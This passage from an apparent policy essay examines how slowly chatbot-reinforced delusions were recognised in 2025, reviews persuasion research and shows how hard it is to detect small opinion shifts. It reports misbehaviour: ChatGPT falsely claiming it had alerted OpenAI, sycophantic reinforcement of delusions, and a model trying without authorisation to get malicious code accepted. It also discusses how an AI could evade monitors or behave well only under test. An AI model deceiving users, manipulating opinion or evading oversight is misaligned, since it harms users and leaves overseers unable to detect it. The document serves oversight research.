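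Industry groups object to the cost and pace of legislation. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills and warned that a patchwork of laws would complicate compliance without protecting children. The patchwork argument is stronger against 50 different reporting forms than against one national form. When California considered expanding SB 243 in January 2026, a coalition including the trade group TechNet objected that nobody had yet seen how the law worked, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026). That was true, but waiting for the first annual reports would have delayed any expansion until mid-2027.

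Small firms have a reasonable case against expensive duties. Adam's Law exempts companies with yearly revenue under $500 million from its audits until 2032. But some companion apps are small businesses with very attached users, and the first publicly known cases involved Replika and Chai, not the largest developers. Forwarding complaints costs much less than an audit, because a firm with few users will receive few complaints. Lawmakers could therefore exempt small firms from audits and still require them to pass on reports of deaths and hospital admissions.

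### What would have shortened the delay in 2025

None of these rules was in force when the pattern emerged. SB 243 and New York's law would not have revealed it even if they had applied that spring, because both concern suicide and self-harm. Adam's Law would not have protected the adults who made up most of the early cases. The European duty began two days before OpenAI's acknowledgement of 4 August, too late to have prompted it sooner. China's assessments might have made a company measure heavy use earlier, but the results go to a regulator, not the public.

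A reporting system like the one for drugs would have helped more, though probably not much with naming the pattern. By the end of April 2025, Etienne Brisson's uncle was in hospital, a mother had complained to the FTC, and Alexander Taylor was dead. Those three cases would have been enough for a signal if the families had known where to report them and someone had been comparing the reports. But relatives on Reddit were making the same connection at about the same time, so the system would have identified the pattern a few weeks earlier at most. Receiving a report is also not enough, since the FTC had the mother's complaint in March and the public still learned of the pattern from Rolling Stone.

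Mandatory disclosure would have saved more time after 4 May 2025, when relatives had described the problem but only OpenAI could measure it. A regulator with the power to demand data could have asked that day how many users showed signs of delusion. If OpenAI had taken 84 days to produce a count, as it did after its August acknowledgement, the first count would have come out on 27 July 2025, three months earlier than it did. This assumes that the regulator acted at once and the company did not contest the demand.

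Case reports would have helped less with dependence, because it has no clear day of onset. Requiring companies to survey heavy users regularly and publish the results, as OpenAI once did voluntarily, would work better.

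## What the delay suggests about noticing subtle influence by more capable AI

A gradual change in someone's opinions may be even harder to report than dependence, because the person may never feel harmed. The history of chatbot delusions therefore suggests a worrying argument about more capable AI:

1. A psychotic episode is conspicuous, yet the public took months or years to recognise that chatbots were reinforcing delusions.
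2. A slow change in what people believe, or in whom they rely on, is much less conspicuous.
3. People will therefore take longer to notice it.
4. If the AI causing the change could also avoid attention, they would take longer still.

The length of the delay depends on the starting date. It was more than three years counting from the arrest at Windsor Castle, but only about a month counting from the launch of Etienne Brisson's support group. About a year is probably the fairest estimate, since doctors at Vanderbilt had recorded four cases by May 2024 and nobody had connected them.

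### Why people noticed the delusions

Delusions alarmed relatives and led to hospital admissions and arrests, which left dated records. The odd titles in the saved conversations helped strangers see that their stories were alike.

A chatbot could make a million people slightly more favourable to a tax cut, or slightly less inclined to phone a sister, without putting anyone in hospital. The sister may notice fewer calls, but people drift apart for many reasons. No one would have a reason to open the saved conversations, and anyone who read them might find every reply accurate. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a chatbot can mislead a careful person just by choosing which true facts to mention.

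The third step is weaker, because people don't always discover subtle harms later than obvious ones. Emotional dependence is less conspicuous than psychosis, yet OpenAI and MIT began measuring it in autumn 2024 and published their results 44 days before Rolling Stone's article. They found signs of it early because they already suspected it and looked for it.

### How far chatbots can move opinions

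Chatbots can change political views quickly when someone instructs them to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 models, each instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The 27 March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points further on a 100-point scale than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

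The March version was apparently the update that OpenAI's staff called GG. An ordinary update had changed how strongly the model could influence people, and outsiders learned this only because they happened to test both versions. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original shift.

A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade for a living or for sport. In Britain, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions. When the AI had to write short messages at human speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for a charity.

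None of these conversations was subtle. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to the covert influence people fear. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to an ordinary chatbot, to an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation, or to a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever it came up. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

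Kalla's result suggests that a chatbot loses most of its influence when it is discreet, which is the best evidence so far against the argument. But the result covers one policy over eight weeks, and that policy may rarely have come up. The experiment also can't show what happens when a chatbot supports someone's existing view, as a sycophantic one does.

Campaigns have also found persuasion difficult because it is hard to get people's attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign sent chatbot text messages to in the 2026 US midterm elections replied. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. This obstacle is much smaller for a chatbot that people already consult every day.

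### Detecting a shift of one point

A one-point shift could decide a close election, and among 800 million users it would mean 8 million changed minds. Suppose that half the population holds an opinion and a chatbot raises the share to 51%. To detect this, researchers could give the chatbot to one randomly chosen group, withhold it from another, and then ask everyone the same question. By the usual standards, they would want an 80% chance of detecting a real shift and a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. Each group would need this many people:

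(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.51 × 0.49) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 39,000

The first bracket reflects the two standards, the second reflects how much the answers vary by chance, and 0.01 is the shift. Because the formula squares the shift, halving it quadruples the number of people needed. If influence grew steadily and reached one point after a year, a four-week test would have to detect a shift of a thirteenth of a point, which would require about 6.6 million people in each group.

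Better questions reduce these numbers. Hackenburg and Tappin's team detected an average effect of only 0.43 points from tailoring arguments to the individual, partly because participants rated their views on a 100-point scale both before and after the conversation. But outside an experiment, there may be no comparison group without the chatbot, and news and prices also change opinions. According to Tadepalli, polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races in the 2026 midterms. He takes this as evidence that AI persuasion had little effect, since Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and still did worse than the polls predicted. This is evidence against a large effect, but a one-point effect could easily go unnoticed when polls are off by four points.

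An average can also stay the same while people change. If the population were evenly split on a policy and a sycophantic chatbot made supporters and opponents equally more certain of their views, the split would stay even. A survey of which side people were on would not detect the change, however many people answered.

Researchers must also know which opinion to ask about. If they tested all 707 issues from the British experiments, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm on each, they would expect about 35 false alarms. Keeping the risk of even one false alarm across all the issues to 5% would take about 116,000 people in each group. A company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit that many, but few outside researchers could.

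### Signs of influence in conversations with Claude

Anthropic has searched its own records for subtler forms of influence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used the company's privacy-preserving Clio method to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It calls a person disempowered in a situation if their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Transcripts seldom reveal what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as when a chatbot confirms a story of persecution or scripts every message a user sends to a partner.

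| What the automatic labels found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a value judgement that was not their own | None |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable | About 0.3% |

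The 0.048% is about 720 conversations in the sample. The method found no adopted value judgements, but this is limited reassurance because it could detect one only if the user recognised it during the same conversation. It would miss a person who had absorbed a chatbot's moral view without realising it.

To look for a trend, the team used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. The share with moderate or severe signs rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, roughly when Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were released. But the rise continued for months, and the mix of users leaving ratings may have changed. The finding became public in January 2026, about seven months after the sharp increase, although Anthropic had described Clio in 2024.

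Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average, including those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief, so their approval gave no warning. Ratings fell below average where users had acted on the chatbot's words and often regretted it. Similarly, in an experiment with 3,996 Americans, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that participants trusted AI more if a model had argued for a conspiracy theory than if it had argued against one. Later corrections reversed the change in belief, but someone has to know that a correction is needed.

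Anthropic's figures come from one company's chatbot, and Claude models did the labelling. The team also analysed each conversation separately, which can miss a slow change across many chats. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* that evidence about cumulative use is generally scarce.

### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

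Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) fear a much larger change of this kind, in which people could permanently lose control even if no AI seeks power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people's work. A government funded by taxes on wages, for example, has a reason to keep its citizens productive and reasonably content. If AI replaces human labour and judgement, that reason weakens, and people also lose ways to push back, such as strikes and spending. Companies that profit from the change can then use their wealth to influence laws and culture.

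Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice their loss of influence and stop it. They answer that noticing may not be enough, because each system puts pressure on the others. They also describe a milder version in which rapid growth hides the loss. Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the Claude study, so the two papers' concerns are not independent.

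The essay *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* disputes that everyone would lose control. It argues that the most convincing scenarios either depend on AI that does not do what people want or end with a few people holding most of the power. On culture, it predicts that people exploited by AI will visibly do badly and others will copy those who flourish. It adds that a slow problem leaves time to respond. In the discussion under *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of the *Gradual Disempowerment* researchers argued that even if everyone had an AI that faithfully represented them, those AIs might not solve collective action problems.

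Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that slows them, such as protest and political conflict. The chatbot episode had both kinds. Relatives organised, families and states sued, and legislatures passed laws. But users also campaigned to keep GPT-4o, and OpenAI did not finally remove it from ChatGPT until 285 days after Rolling Stone's article. The relatives' role supports the prediction that visible damage attracts attention, but it provides little evidence about people whose opinions shift while their jobs, health and friendships stay the same.

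### Whether the chatbots of 2025 are a fair precedent

One reply to the original argument is that nobody was looking in 2025. The delay would then partly reflect OpenAI's priorities rather than the difficulty of detecting the harm, since the company published a count within three months of acknowledging the problem. Anthropic's search for users who hand their moral judgements to a chatbot suggests that a company can look for a subtle harm without waiting for hospital admissions to rise. Still, someone has to think of the harm and then act on the idea, and more than two years passed between Østergaard's hypothesis and a search of patients' records.

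Better tools now exist, including automatic labels and tests that follow a conversation over many messages, but both work best on harms that researchers have already described. To look for less familiar harms, a company could keep a randomly chosen group of users on an older model for a year and ask both them and users of the newer model about their beliefs, friendships and habits. This would require broad questions and users willing to answer them, but not a separate label for every possible harm.

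The third reply is that the chatbots of 2025 did not hide. ChatGPT even advised users to contact journalists. Some of its messages may have delayed discovery, such as when it falsely told Allan Brooks that it had alerted OpenAI, but nothing suggests they were part of a plan to avoid attention. A system with such a plan could leave out the strange titles and behave well whenever it recognised a test.

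Some evidence suggests that models may try to influence people without permission. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that a model working on a cybersecurity challenge in summer 2026 tried, without authorisation, to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. However, the attempt served one immediate task, which is very different from steering millions of people's opinions for years.

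Some lessons apply to more capable AI whether or not it has hidden aims. A company can have evidence of a harm and still miss it, and user satisfaction doesn't show that a product is safe. Outsiders found the delusions largely through crises, so an influence that causes no crisis is likely to go unnoticed unless someone decides to measure it.

The stronger claim, that a capable AI could steer public opinion undetected, needs several further assumptions. The system would have to push many users in the same direction, whereas sycophancy pushes each person further in the direction they were already going. Its effects would have to accumulate faster than they fade, but Kalla's experiment found little sign of that over eight weeks. It would also have to escape monitoring, which would be easier if the model that labels conversations shared its aims or blind spots. A random comparison of users'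 opinions would be harder to evade, because it measures the result without relying on anyone recognising something suspicious in the chatbot's replies.
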